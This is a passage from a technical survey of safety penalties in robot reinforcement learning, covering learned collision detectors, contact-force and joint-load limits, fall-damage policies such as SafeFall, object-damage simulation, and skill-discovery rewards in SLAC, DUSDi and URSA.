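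Gao and colleagues accounted for this difference in training by weighting the error by 6 when their network classified a colliding pose as free, and by 4 when it classified a free pose as colliding. On a million new poses, the network missed 2.61 per cent of collisions and raised false alarms for 4.12 per cent of free poses. Most errors were close to the boundary, where links barely touch or barely miss each other.

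A safety margin therefore greatly reduces missed collisions. When Gao and colleagues treated every predicted distance under 3 mm as a collision, the share of missed collisions fell to 0.22 per cent. With a 5 mm margin, it fell to 0.029 per cent. The margin also rules out more collision-free poses, which matters for a hand whose fingers have to work close together.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Collision Detection Framework for Enhancing Collision-Free Robot Motion*, used a support vector machine instead of a neural network. It stores the training poses that best define the boundary between free and colliding, and gives a new pose q the score

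S(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ e^(−γ‖q − qᵢ‖²) + b

Each stored pose qᵢ raises the score if it was free (yᵢ = 1) and lowers it if it was colliding (yᵢ = −1). Its influence shrinks as its distance from q grows, at a rate controlled by γ, which the designers choose. Training sets each pose's weight αᵢ and the constant b. For a seven-joint arm, Zhu and colleagues trained the machine on 100,000 poses labelled by FCL, of which it stored 10,446.

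They report that it recognised 98 per cent of the collisions and 88 per cent of the free poses in a test set of 50,000 poses, with an overall accuracy of 97 per cent. These figures are consistent only if more than four-fifths of the test poses were collisions, which would be surprising for a single arm in random poses, so the two rates may have been swapped. If so, the machine missed 12 per cent of collisions, far too many for a safety penalty without a generous margin.

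### False forces from overlapping links

A learned detector can be no more reliable than the geometric checker that labels its training data, and a detailed model of the robot can cause the checker to report false collisions. When Meng and colleagues switched their falling humanoid to full collision meshes, the meshes of neighbouring parts overlapped slightly in the simulator, although the parts fit together precisely on the real robot.

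A physics simulator treats any overlap between two parts as a collision and calculates a force to push them apart. But a shared joint holds neighbouring links in place, so any overlap between them remains, and the calculated force can become enormous, unlike anything on the real robot. Meng and colleagues found that these forces distorted the collision part of their reward.

If every pose had the same false contact, the robot would lose the same amount of reward whatever it did, and the penalty would not change which behaviour was best. But if the overlap depends on the joint angle, the robot would learn to avoid, say, bending its elbow past a certain point, although the real elbow bends there safely. If the penalty keeps growing with force, a large false force could also outweigh a real blow to the torso. A yes/no flag or a penalty that levels off limits the size of the error but doesn't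 remove it.

Meng and colleagues penalised contact forces between non-neighbouring links and between the robot and the ground, but not between neighbouring links. To protect the connections between neighbours, they penalised the *joint reaction force*, the force a joint must exert to hold its two links together. This force rises when a real impact travels through the joint, and they compared it with a limit from each joint's hardware specifications. They also discarded any random starting pose in which the robot was already colliding with itself.

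Leaving out direct neighbours may not be enough for every robot. In a compact wrist, for example, two links separated by a short third one can also overlap. Designers can find such pairs by sampling many poses and looking for contacts that appear in nearly all of them. They can then correct the shapes or remove the pair from the list, but if they remove it, the program will also miss any real collision between those two links.

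The joint reaction force is also less specific than a contact force. It rises when the robot hits the floor or lifts something heavy, so penalising it discourages joint overload from any cause. That suits a robot that is learning to fall. A household robot would need limits high enough to allow normal lifting, so a light self-collision might go unpenalised.

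## Other unsafe states: excessive force, falls and damage

Geometry is enough to tell whether an elbow touches the torso, but whether the contact causes damage depends on how hard the parts hit and how much they can withstand. A simulator has no built-in measure of damage, so designers pick quantities it does calculate, such as the force on a hand or the torque at a wrist, and set a limit for each.

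### Contact force

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines safe contact by limits on the force, how fast it rises and its *impulse* (the force multiplied by the time it acts). Fragile surfaces can have lower limits. Standards such as ISO/TS 15066 give permissible values for contact with people, but designers mostly have to choose the limits for other contact themselves.

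The task often determines how low the force limit can be. *FORGE* (2024) trains assembly policies entirely in simulation and then runs them on a real arm. One test used a connector that needs 15 N to snap into place, so a limit of 10 N would have made the task impossible. The user can therefore set a different maximum force for each run. In training, the policy loses reward whenever the simulated force exceeds that maximum. According to *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), which uses a similar penalty, the policy learns to stay under the limit however stiff the arm's controller is. It also senses the force as it works, so it can reduce that force on the real robot even where the simulator was wrong.

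Simulators often calculate force incorrectly. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared several simulators with motion-capture recordings of a real arm. The simulators reproduced the arm's movement well, but not the contact between objects. One reason is that on a stiff surface, a small error in position causes a large error in force. If a surface pushes back with 20 N for every millimetre of indentation, a simulator that places a fingertip half a millimetre too deep overestimates the force by 10 N.

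Real contact forces also vary from one attempt to the next. *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017) reports variations of up to 20 per cent that sensor noise could not explain. The same study found that MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, softens contacts slightly to run faster, which makes its predictions less accurate.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, sent the same commands to a real robot finger and to its simulated version in MuJoCo. Over three taps, the simulated and real forces typically differed by 5.3 N. That error matters little for a threshold of 70 N, as in SLAC's force term if its unit is the newton, but it would be about a third of a 15 N limit for a delicate object. Cha and colleagues therefore trained their force estimator on real measurements, which reduced its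 typical error to 0.25 N. With feedback from the estimator, the robot moved ten out of ten boxes without damage, compared with seven out of ten when it closed its fingers by a fixed plan.

Even a simulator's settings can change the measured force. *GS-Playground* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated gripper held a cube still. The force on the fingers oscillated strongly with one of MuJoCo's methods for advancing the simulation from step to step, but stayed nearly constant with another. A penalty for exceeding a force threshold could therefore apply with one method and not the other, although the robot was doing the same thing.

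### Loads on joints and motors

The limits for a robot's joints usually come from its specifications. The most reliable is the joint limit, the angle at which a joint reaches its mechanical stop. A simulator tracks joint angles almost exactly, so it can give a good estimate of the risk of hitting a stop without modelling contact.

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used several such limits for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Their reward includes penalties for moving a joint past its limit and for hitting the joint's stop at speed. The penalty for hitting the stop grows with the square of the speed. Another penalty applies when a motor's torque exceeds 95 per cent of its maximum.

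The torque that the controller requests is also easy to calculate:

τ = K_p (a − q) − K_d q̇

where a is the target angle, q the current angle and q̇ the joint's speed. K_p sets how strongly the motor pulls towards the target and K_d how strongly it resists movement. Real motors do not follow the request exactly, but the simulated figure is a reasonable start.

Loads from an impact are harder to estimate because any error in the simulated contact force carries over into the joint reaction forces and torques.

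A specified limit may also be well below the load that breaks a part. Motors can often briefly withstand three to five times their rated continuous torque, according to Meng and colleagues, whose SafeFall system trains a G1 to fall with less damage. A penalty that starts at the rated torque therefore leaves a margin that can absorb some of the simulator's errors.

### Falls

A robot can be falling long before it hits the ground, and no single tilt angle separates a stumble from a fall. Meng and colleagues trained a network to tell the two apart. They disturbed a walking robot in simulation with pushes, slips, trips, delays and other faults they had seen on hardware, and recorded 81,920 sequences that ended in falls. They labelled the first two-thirds of each sequence as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left out the uncertain part between.

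When the last 0.2 seconds were labelled as falling, the network gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misjudged 0.06 per cent of stable states. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds raised the average warning to 0.70 seconds and the error rate to 0.16 per cent. Once the network detects a fall, a second policy takes over solely to land the robot with little damage.

For that policy, the contact part of the penalty is

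(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ [fᵢ − mᵢg]₊ + 0.3 · maxᵢ wᵢ [fᵢ − mᵢg]₊

where fᵢ is the contact force on body part i, mᵢg is that part's own weight, and N is the number of parts in contact. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a part that merely rests on the ground adds nothing. Meng and colleagues chose the weights wᵢ according to replacement cost and importance: 1,000 for parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. A force of 1 N on a hand therefore counts as much as 2,000 N on the torso.

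The penalty is also lower when the load is spread. If one thigh hits the ground with 1,000 N more than its weight, its weighted force is 500 and the penalty is 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 650. If both thighs share the force equally, the penalty is 250 + 0.3 × 250 = 325. But the robot can also lower the penalty without reducing the thigh's impact force. If it rests an elbow lightly on the ground, N rises from 1 to 2 and the penalty falls from 650 to 400. The second term limits this loophole because it depends only on the largest weighted force.

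Two other penalties cover joint reaction forces and torques above the motors' ratings. Meng and colleagues then compared the trained policy with three alternatives in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In the alternatives, the robot kept trying to walk, held an upright pose with its arms and legs close to its body, or switched to damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement.

| Average peak in a simulated fall | Kept trying to walk | Held upright pose | Damping mode | SafeFall |
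|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force (N) | 4,036 | 3,132 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Joint reaction force (N) | 4,096 | 3,064 | 2,844 | 1,361 |
| Joint torque (N·m) | 613 | 402 | 304 | 132 |
| Torque as a multiple of the motor's limit | 12.45 | 6.44 | 5.73 | 2.47 |
| Impulse in one time step (N·s) | 426 | 260 | 220 | 181 |
| Contact with protected parts (%) | 99 | 82 | 56 | 0.7 |

In Meng and colleagues' headline figures, SafeFall reduced contact force by 68.3 per cent and torque by 78.4 per cent compared with the walking policy. Damping mode is a fairer comparison, since it needs no training and did best of the three alternatives on most measures. Against damping mode, the reductions were 59 per cent for contact force and 57 per cent for torque.

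All of these figures come from simulation. Meng and colleagues also tested a real G1 by pushing it, tripping it while it ran at three metres per second, and making it step off a 30 cm platform. The robot braced itself with its elbows and turned its hands away from the ground. Using motion capture, they measured a peak impulse over 100 milliseconds of 286 N·s, 22 per cent less than the 367 N·s in damping mode. They did not measure contact forces, joint forces or torques on the hardware. The impulse does not show how large these were, because a short, hard blow can have the same impulse as a longer, gentler one.

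The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) presents a policy that uses vision to handle varied terrain.

A designer can easily reward the wrong quantity. In their first attempts, Shi and colleagues rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms, and it learned to land on straight arms, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. When they used the penalties on force, torque and joint stops instead, the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the load. This method had the lowest contact forces of the four they compared in simulation, though the robot hit its joint stops slightly harder than one that just held its starting pose. They also pushed over a real G1, which braced itself in the same way, but they reported no forces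 from that test.

### Damage to objects

Household objects rarely come with a specified breaking force. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added an estimate of damage to two existing simulators. Each object, and the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever the load on one of its parts exceeds a threshold. At every physics step, the mechanical damage is

load = α F_∥ + β F_⊥

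damage = Λ · max(load − E, 0)

F_∥ is the force in the direction the part is accelerating, which is large in an impact. F_⊥ is the remaining force, which is large when something squeezes or presses the part without moving it. The weights α and β set how much each kind of force counts, E is the threshold, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up.

The researchers set all four numbers by hand for each object. The table's last column shows the health lost in one step when the load is 5 above the threshold.

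| Item | α | β | E | Λ | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | All 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 5 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 | 1 |

The numbers are rough. A beer bottle has the same threshold as a wineglass, for example, while a wine bottle's is more than three times as high. Balaji and colleagues want a usable warning of unsafe contact, not an exact model of materials, and suggest that users start from a similar object and adjust its values.

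The settings for the robot are more worrying. Its damage threshold is 70, the same number as in SLAC, which shares an author with *OOPSIEVERSE*. The simulator counts only a hundredth of an impact's force, so a 5,000 N blow that knocks an arm straight back would give a load of 50, which is below the threshold and registers no damage. These settings can detect the robot pressing too hard on a worktop, but would miss most violent collisions, including an elbow hitting the torso.

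To train a policy, Balaji and colleagues subtract the damage from the task reward:

r = r_task − w (d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

The last two terms cover heat or cold and spilled liquid, and w is the weight of the whole penalty. The paper describes it as a penalty for damage to objects, so the results show how well it protects plates and cups but give little evidence of whether it would protect the robot.

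In the clearest test, a simulated robot had to put a plate down on a counter. Its task reward depended on the distance to the target, with a bonus for success. With that reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that reduced the distance fastest. An attempt counted as safe if every object kept a health above 95, and the robot completed the task safely in almost no attempts. With the damage penalty at a weight of 2, it learned to put the plate down gently and succeeded safely in more than 80 per cent of attempts.

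Further training with the penalty raised safe completion from 20 to 100 per cent for a robot that moved a cup of water, but only from 13 to 33 per cent for one that put a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects. In the cereal task, the researchers kept the original policy fixed and trained a second network to steer it, so the robot was probably limited to movements that the original policy could already produce. A task policy that chooses among SLAC's fixed behaviours has the same limitation.

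Balaji and colleagues also tested a real arm, using policies trained without this penalty. They trained the policies in the simulator to imitate human demonstrations, after removing every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 points of health. Over two tasks, these policies behaved unsafely, for example by spilling water on a laptop, in 15 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for policies trained on demonstrations by people who had no damage display. In this small test, with 20 attempts per method, the damage estimates were therefore good enough to improve behaviour outside the simulator. It is still unknown whether a policy trained with the penalty would transfer as well.

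### Penalties can speed up learning

In an early study, *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) found that a safety penalty sped up learning, even though it discourages the robot from trying things. They trained an industrial arm to insert parts into tight openings. A position-controlled arm keeps pushing toward the commanded position even if something is in the way, so a small error against a metal surface can produce a large force.

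The researchers allowed ordinary contact and counted a collision only when the force exceeded a set maximum. A collision ended the attempt. Before weighting, the reward was −10 for a safety violation and +200 for completing the task. The system also rejected any command that would have sent the arm to a position it could not reach or moved a joint too fast.

In simulation, they trained eight versions of the controller with the penalty for violations and eight without it. With the penalty, the robot learned to reach a score of 100 in about 12,000 steps, or ten minutes of movement, compared with up to 20,000 steps without it. A likely explanation is that each collision cut an attempt short, so a robot that collided less had more time to practise the insertion. The scoring does not explain the difference, because removing a penalty can only raise the score for the same behaviour.

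The penalty also reduced collisions in all eight versions. On average, they fell from 386 to 267 per training session, or by 31 per cent, with reductions ranging from 1 to 53 per cent. The paper gives larger percentages, up to 115, because it divides each difference by the lower count.

Both comparisons come only from simulation. On a real arm, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained the two best versions, always with the penalty, for about 17 minutes of movement per session. Fitting a ring onto a bolt caused an average of 34 collisions per session with one version and 45 with the other. Inserting a peg into a slightly flexible pulley caused 4 and 26, respectively. The arm could therefore learn on hardware, but because every session used the penalty, the results don't show how much it helped there. Even with a penalty, a robot that has to learn from collisions on the real machine still has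 its first collisions there.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Designers cannot foresee every way a robot might do damage. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied robots controlled by a coding agent, a language model that writes control programs, runs them and revises them after seeing the result. The agent keeps what it has learned as notes and code instead of training a policy. It added safety rules after several accidents on real robots.

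In one session, an arm loading an air fryer moved into an unusual posture and its elbow hit a camera. The agent then restricted the arm to more natural postures and marked the space around the cameras as off limits. Later, it declined to pick up a banana in front of the same camera because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of it, and asked the operator to move the banana. In another session, a mobile robot turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. Before every later move, the agent checked the whole area the base would sweep.

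The third rule came from a human operator. The mobile robot tried to lift a bucket while squatting, which overloaded its wrist and stopped it. The operator told the agent to stand up before lifting, and the agent saved this advice for later tasks.

The agent also set a numerical threshold from its own failures, this time in simulation. A humanoid had to step over a bar. When its trailing foot started less than about 36 cm from the bar, the robot got across in all 27 attempts. When the foot started up to 6 or 7 cm further back, the robot fell in 4 of 13. The agent then planned its steps to start the foot within the safer distance.

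These rules are specific and easy to inspect, but each one the agent learned on a real robot required at least one accident. Huang and colleagues describe individual cases and do not measure how many later accidents the rules prevented.

A penalty in simulation can also prevent the first accident, but only if the designers have defined the unsafe state and the simulator contains what causes it. SLAC's collision penalty could cover an elbow hitting a camera only if someone had put the camera in the simulated scene. Adding a heavy bucket to the scene would not have made the penalty cover the overloaded wrist, because SLAC's formula has no term for the load on a joint. Only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used tracks temperature, so in the other a robot could damage its hand by holding it over a lit stove and receive no penalty.

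Latent safety filters learn to recognise danger from examples, which reduces the need to write a formula for each hazard, but the examples must include the failures the filter should prevent. After an accident, designers can add the missing object or penalty to the simulator. In SLAC, they would then have to retrain the decoder before the robot's behaviours changed, whereas a rule in a control program can apply from the next movement.

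## Training safe behaviours in a low-fidelity simulator

SLAC's decoder learns its behaviours in a simulated scene that contains the robot, one piece of furniture and little else. Hu and colleagues built two such scenes in iGibson, a simulator of household interiors. Each took less than 20 minutes because they used ready-made object models and did not try to copy a particular room.

### What the simulated scenes contain

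In one scene, the robot starts in front of a whiteboard without marker traces. In the other, it starts in front of a table that serves only to trigger the collision penalty. Neither scene has a reward for doing a task.

The whiteboard scene has no obstacles either, although one of the real tasks has an obstacle between the robot and the board. The decoder is never trained to go around it, so the task policy has to learn this on the physical robot.

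The scenes can look crude because the decoder does not use the camera. It receives only the previous action, readings from the robot's body, the distance and angle to the furniture and, in the whiteboard scene, a record of the hand's contact with the board. On the physical robot, a simple program estimates the distance and angle by fitting a straight line to sensor data. These inputs therefore mean nearly the same thing in simulation and in reality. However, none of them would reveal a chair or a person beside the robot, so the decoder cannot adjust the robot's movements to avoid one.

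The decoder's inputs may not show exactly where the arms are. The task policy receives seven numbers from the robot's body, but specifying even the position and orientation of both hands takes twelve. If the decoder receives the same seven, it has to avoid self-collision partly by keeping to movements that are safe in most arm positions.

### Why penalties alone are not enough

A robot trained on the safety reward alone would learn to stand still, because that avoids every penalty. All of its latent actions would be the same, so the task policy would have nothing to choose from.

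In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move in many different ways, with penalties for unwanted contact, jerky movement and wasted energy. These penalties made the robot prefer standing still to very dynamic motion.

An unrestrained reward for varied movement has the opposite problem. Two earlier methods, LSD and METRA, reward a robot for travelling as far as possible in whatever direction the skill specifies. In Atanassov and colleagues' simulations, nearly all the skills learned this way were fast, and a robot using LSD's skills repeatedly overshot its target. The researchers therefore gave each skill a length as well as a direction, and rewarded the robot for matching both. The robot then learned slow skills as well as fast ones. A real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, used them to walk to two targets in turn and stop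 at each.

The design of the skill reward can therefore make behaviour safer or more dangerous before any penalty applies. SLAC's skill reward depends on how clearly the robot's behaviours differ from each other, and does not favour speed or distance.

### How the skill reward works

The skill reward comes from DUSDi, a method that Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. DUSDi divides the scene into parts and gives each part its own *factor*, a variable with a few possible values. A latent action assigns a value to every factor.

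SLAC uses five factors with four values each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible latent actions. In the whiteboard scene, the four parts are the hand's contact with the board, the force of that contact, the robot's base position and the camera's view. In the table scene, they are the positions of the left and right hands relative to the table, the base position and the view. Since there are five factors, one part in each scene presumably has two.

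Ideally, anyone who could see only the camera's view could tell which value the view factor had, and anyone who could see only the other parts could not. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For factor Zᵢ and its part of the scene Sᵢ, it is

I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) = H(Zᵢ) − H(Zᵢ | Sᵢ)

H(Zᵢ) is the uncertainty about the factor's value before looking at the scene, and H(Zᵢ | Sᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains after looking at part i. In training, the program picks each of the four values equally often, so H(Zᵢ) is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the part reveals the value completely, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.39; if it reveals nothing, the mutual information is zero.

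DUSDi's objective adds this up over all the factors and subtracts a penalty for affecting other parts:

J = Σᵢ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ]

S₋ᵢ stands for every part except part i. The weight λ has to be below 1 because some parts of a scene depend on each other. For example, a hand cannot press on the board without touching it, so the contact factor always contains some information about the force. With a large λ, the penalty for this dependence could cancel the reward for controlling the contact, and the robot would have no reason to learn that control. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all their DUSDi experiments.

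Calculating mutual information exactly would require the true probability of each value given the state of the scene, which nobody knows. DUSDi estimates it with *discriminators*, networks trained to predict a factor's value from part of the scene. If qᵢ(zᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct value, then

I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) ≥ log 4 + E[ log qᵢ(zᵢ | sᵢ) ]

where E is the average over many steps. The inequality holds because no set of predictions can score better on average than the true probabilities. The two sides are equal when the discriminator is perfect.

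A second discriminator for each factor predicts its value from all the other parts. The constant log 4 does not depend on what the robot does, so DUSDi drops it, and the reward at each step is

r_skill = Σᵢ [ log qᵢ(zᵢ | sᵢ) − λ log q₋ᵢ(zᵢ | s₋ᵢ) ]

Before the view factor has any effect, the first discriminator can only guess, so it gives the correct value a probability of 0.25, and the first term is log 0.25 = −1.39. If the robot learns to look in a different direction for each value, the probability rises towards 1 and the term towards 0. The second term adds as much as 0.14 if the other parts give no clue to the value. If the robot also drove to a different spot for each view, the second discriminator could infer the value from the base position, and most of that 0.14 would disappear.

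The second term has a weakness, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. To guarantee a limit on the influence on other parts, they would need an estimate that is never too low. The discriminator's estimate is instead never too high, so a poor discriminator can miss some of the influence. They kept this estimate because the alternative is complicated to compute.

DUSDi still separated the factors well in tests, all of which were in simulation. On a household robot, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for disentanglement, which measures how far each factor affects only one part of the scene. A version with the same factors but an objective that treated the scene as a whole scored 0.02. DUSDi also did better than earlier methods on later tasks that required controlling several things at once, though not on simple walking.

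### The training loop

DUSDi by itself has no concept of danger, so SLAC adds the safety reward:

r_latent = r_skill + r_safe

Training begins with an empty memory and an untrained decoder. The program randomly draws a value for each of the five factors and runs the decoder with those values for 50 steps. The decoder reads its inputs at every step, so it can react to what happens during a latent action. The program stores each step with the factor values, then draws new values and repeats. Sixteen copies of the scene run in parallel.

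The first 24,000 steps are a warm-up, which normally means the program collects them before it starts training the networks. On a physical robot, they would be 40 minutes of untrained movement, nearly as long as SLAC's entire real-world training.

After the warm-up, the program trains the Q-function and the decoder on random batches of stored steps. If the discriminators are learned, it updates them first. The program calculates a step's reward each time it draws the step, so the skill reward can change as the discriminators improve, but the safety reward stays the same.

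Soft actor-critic usually adds a bonus for random actions to keep the robot exploring. Hu and colleagues set this bonus to zero for the decoder, so it can settle on predictable movements. This probably helps with safety later, because the bonus would keep some noise in every motor command.

The whole process takes ten million steps, or 200,000 latent actions, so each of the 1,024 combinations comes up about 195 times on average. That is enough to practise every combination, but only from a small sample of the possible arm and base positions. A dangerous pairing of latent action and starting position could be too rare in training for the penalty to have much effect.

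### One Q-function for each reward term

With five factors, the skill reward is a sum of ten terms, two for each factor. A single Q-function is trained only on the total, which doesn't directly indicate whether the camera or the left hand caused a drop. Changes in one term can also hide changes in another.

DUSDi avoids this by training a separate Q-function for each factor. Let rₜ,ᵢ be the reward for factor i at step t. The proof that the separate Q-functions add up to the full one takes three lines:

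Q(s, a, z) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ rₜ,ᵢ ]

= Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ᵢ ]

= Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a, z)

The second line follows because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This is true even if the factors influence each other, as long as every Qᵢ describes the same policy. The program trains each Qᵢ on its own reward and uses their sum to adjust the policy.

Hu and colleagues tested the split by measuring how accurately the discriminators could identify each factor's value. The split made little difference in a simple two-dimensional game, but it made the factors much easier to identify with ten simulated agents to control at once, or with the household robot.

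The same proof works for any reward that is a sum, so a designer could give the safety reward its own Q-function. This would show how much predicted danger each action adds, separately from its benefit for the skills. According to its pseudocode, the 2025 version of SLAC trains one Q-function on the combined reward in simulation. It uses separate Q-functions on the physical robot, one for each term of the task reward.

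Hu and colleagues also limit which factors each Q-function receives. A reward for driving to a certain place, for example, depends almost entirely on the base factor. Leaving out the other factors prevents the network from learning false connections, and each factor learns only from rewards it can affect. The researchers specify by hand which factors affect each reward.

The collision penalty needs more care than the other terms because the base and both arms can cause a collision. If a designer left one arm's factor out of the collision term, the robot would never learn to adjust that factor to avoid collisions. Contact between the forearms depends on both arms, so the Q-function for that contact would need both factors.

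### Whether a collision can be worth it

The robot can trade one reward for the other because the two are added together. The table shows how much different changes would be worth over one latent action of 50 steps, without discounting. These figures are calculated from the formulas for a learned discriminator, and Hu and colleagues did not measure them.

| Change over one latent action | Effect on total reward |
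|---|---|
| One factor goes from chance to certainty | +69.3 |
| All five factors go from chance to certainty | +346.6 |
| One factor stops affecting other parts | +6.9 |
| The robot is in collision at every step | −10 |
| The robot is in collision with excessive force at every step | −12.5 |

Making one factor fully recognisable adds 1.39 to the reward per step, almost seven times the collision penalty of 0.2. If a robot could do this only by leaning on the table, it would earn more reward by doing so.

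Even a small improvement in recognition could outweigh the collision penalty of 0.2. The reward rises by log(p₂/p₁) when the probability of the correct value rises from p₁ to p₂, so the gain exceeds 0.2 when the probability grows by more than about 22 per cent. An increase from 80 to 98 per cent is just enough.

Force is a clearer example. In the whiteboard scene, the robot needs four levels of force that a discriminator can tell apart. If one level is above the threshold, the penalty is only 0.05 per step, provided touching the board does not count as a collision. The robot could use four gentler levels instead, but if those are harder to tell apart, the small penalty gives it little reason to do so.

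In most cases, though, the robot can make its behaviours distinct without hitting anything. Two arm positions in free space are as easy to tell apart as one in free space and one against the torso, so a collision brings no benefit and even a small penalty makes the robot prefer the safe option. The weights are a problem mainly where contact is the easiest way to affect something.

The 2025 version of SLAC gives the skill reward without the logarithms, probably by mistake, since the derivation requires them. With the formula as printed, going from chance to certainty would raise the reward by 0.75, which is still more than three times the collision penalty.

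The calculation does not apply directly to the decoder for the physical robot, a Tiago, because Hu and colleagues set its discriminators by hand. Each value of a factor then works like a fixed goal for one part of the scene, and the robot gets more reward for reaching it. If designers choose goals that the robot can reach without a collision, it has no reason to collide. They could also set all four force levels below the threshold.

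Hand-set goals therefore probably contribute to SLAC's safety along with the four penalties, but designers must know in advance which behaviours will be useful. The added reward for staying near the board or table works against safety. Without the size of that reward or the exact goals, nobody can work out from the published weights when a collision would increase this decoder's total reward.

A designer who uses learned discriminators could raise the collision penalty above 1.39, so that no single factor could outweigh a collision. Preventing all five factors together from outweighing one would take a penalty of about 7 per step, or slightly more if the effects on other parts are included. A penalty that large might make the robot avoid the furniture altogether. The designer could instead replace the fixed penalty with a limit on collisions.

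### A limit on danger instead of a price

URSA is a method that learns skills directly on a physical robot, without a simulator. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, tested it on the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. The robot learns many ways of walking, and each skill describes an average property of the movement, such as how long each foot is on the ground. For each skill z, the robot solves the problem

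maximise V(s, z), subject to d(s, z) ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

V is the expected reward for walking, d is the difference between the robot's movement and the requested skill, and δ is the largest difference allowed. C is the expected total *cost*, which measures danger separately from the reward.

In SLAC, a collision always costs the same. URSA adjusts the importance of safety during training with a number u between 0 and 1. A second number, m, does the same for matching the skill. The robot then learns to maximise

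(1 − u)(1 − m)V − m(1 − u)(d − δ) − uC

The weight u rises when the predicted cost is too high and falls when the cost is under control, letting the robot work on its skills again. At u = 1 the first two terms vanish and only safety counts, so walking reward can't offset the danger. Both numbers come from networks that take the state and the skill as inputs, so a risky skill can get a stricter setting than a safe one.

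Everything depends on how the designers define the cost. In the main experiment, Grillotti and colleagues used 0.7 minus a score for how upright the robot is. A robot that is more upright than necessary therefore gets a negative cost, which can make up for a later fall. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly upright robot gets −0.3 per step and a fully overturned one gets +0.7. Ignoring discounting, the robot could spend 30 per cent of its time overturned and still meet the limit:

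0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

In practice, the robot also has an incentive to stay upright, because it gets no reward for walking forward otherwise. In a second experiment, the researchers set negative costs to zero so that safe moments could no longer cancel out dangerous ones. *Physical AI* points out that methods of this kind still limit the average cost and do not guarantee safety on every run.

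URSA also guards against unsafe behaviour when it selects skills. It keeps a collection of 4,096 examples of what the robot has done and chooses new skills close to them. It leaves out any example in which the robot is in an unsafe state. The robot can still fall while learning, but the fall does not become a skill to practise.

The robot learned from five hours of real movement. To reduce the practice it needed, the program also trained a model that predicts the results of actions, and used the model's 15-step predictions to improve the policy. The skills were useful when Grillotti and colleagues disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot try eight skills to find one that still worked. URSA did better than the comparison methods in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though the real results came from only two training runs.

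These results show that varied skills can help a damaged robot, but they do not include the number of falls during training. People also had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area. A small four-legged robot can survive many falls, but a two-armed robot beside a table could do more damage in its first few minutes. The penalty covers only posture, so two legs knocking together would not count as unsafe.

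### A style reward for four-legged robots

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues' *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) is closer to SLAC, because the robot learns its skills in simulation with penalties for contact. They trained 2,048 simulated copies of the ANYmal-D in parallel, which took less than a day on one graphics card, and then used the policy on the real robot without further training.

Like DUSDi, their method gives each part of the robot's state, such as position, turning speed or body height, its own factor. It can also use a different skill reward for each factor. METRA suits position, because a robot can keep travelling further. They used DIAYN for turning. This earlier method, which DUSDi builds on, rewards behaviours that a discriminator can tell apart.

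Two parts of the reward encourage safe behaviour. The first is a set of penalties that always apply, for things like excessive torque and joints moving past their limits. The second is a *style* reward for standing in a stable, level posture without unwanted contact. The style reward and each skill have their own adjustable weights, which the policy receives as inputs, so an operator can ask for more or less of each.

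The style reward deducts 30 for each unwanted contact of a thigh, shank or the robot's base, and 0.2 times the squared change in the commands. The ratio of these weights is 150 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in SLAC's safety reward. The robots and commands differ, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Cathomen and colleagues gave contact far more importance relative to smooth movement than SLAC did.

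The researchers trained the robot five times with the style reward and five times without it, and measured how often each kind of body part touched something it should not have.

| Unwanted contact, per cent of steps | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Shanks | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Thighs | 4.04 | 0.03 |

Thigh contact fell from about one step in 25 to one in 3,300. In this case, safer training also made the robot easier to control. The score for how well its movement matched the requested skill rose from 0.27 to 0.68 for position and from 0.56 to 0.72 for turning.

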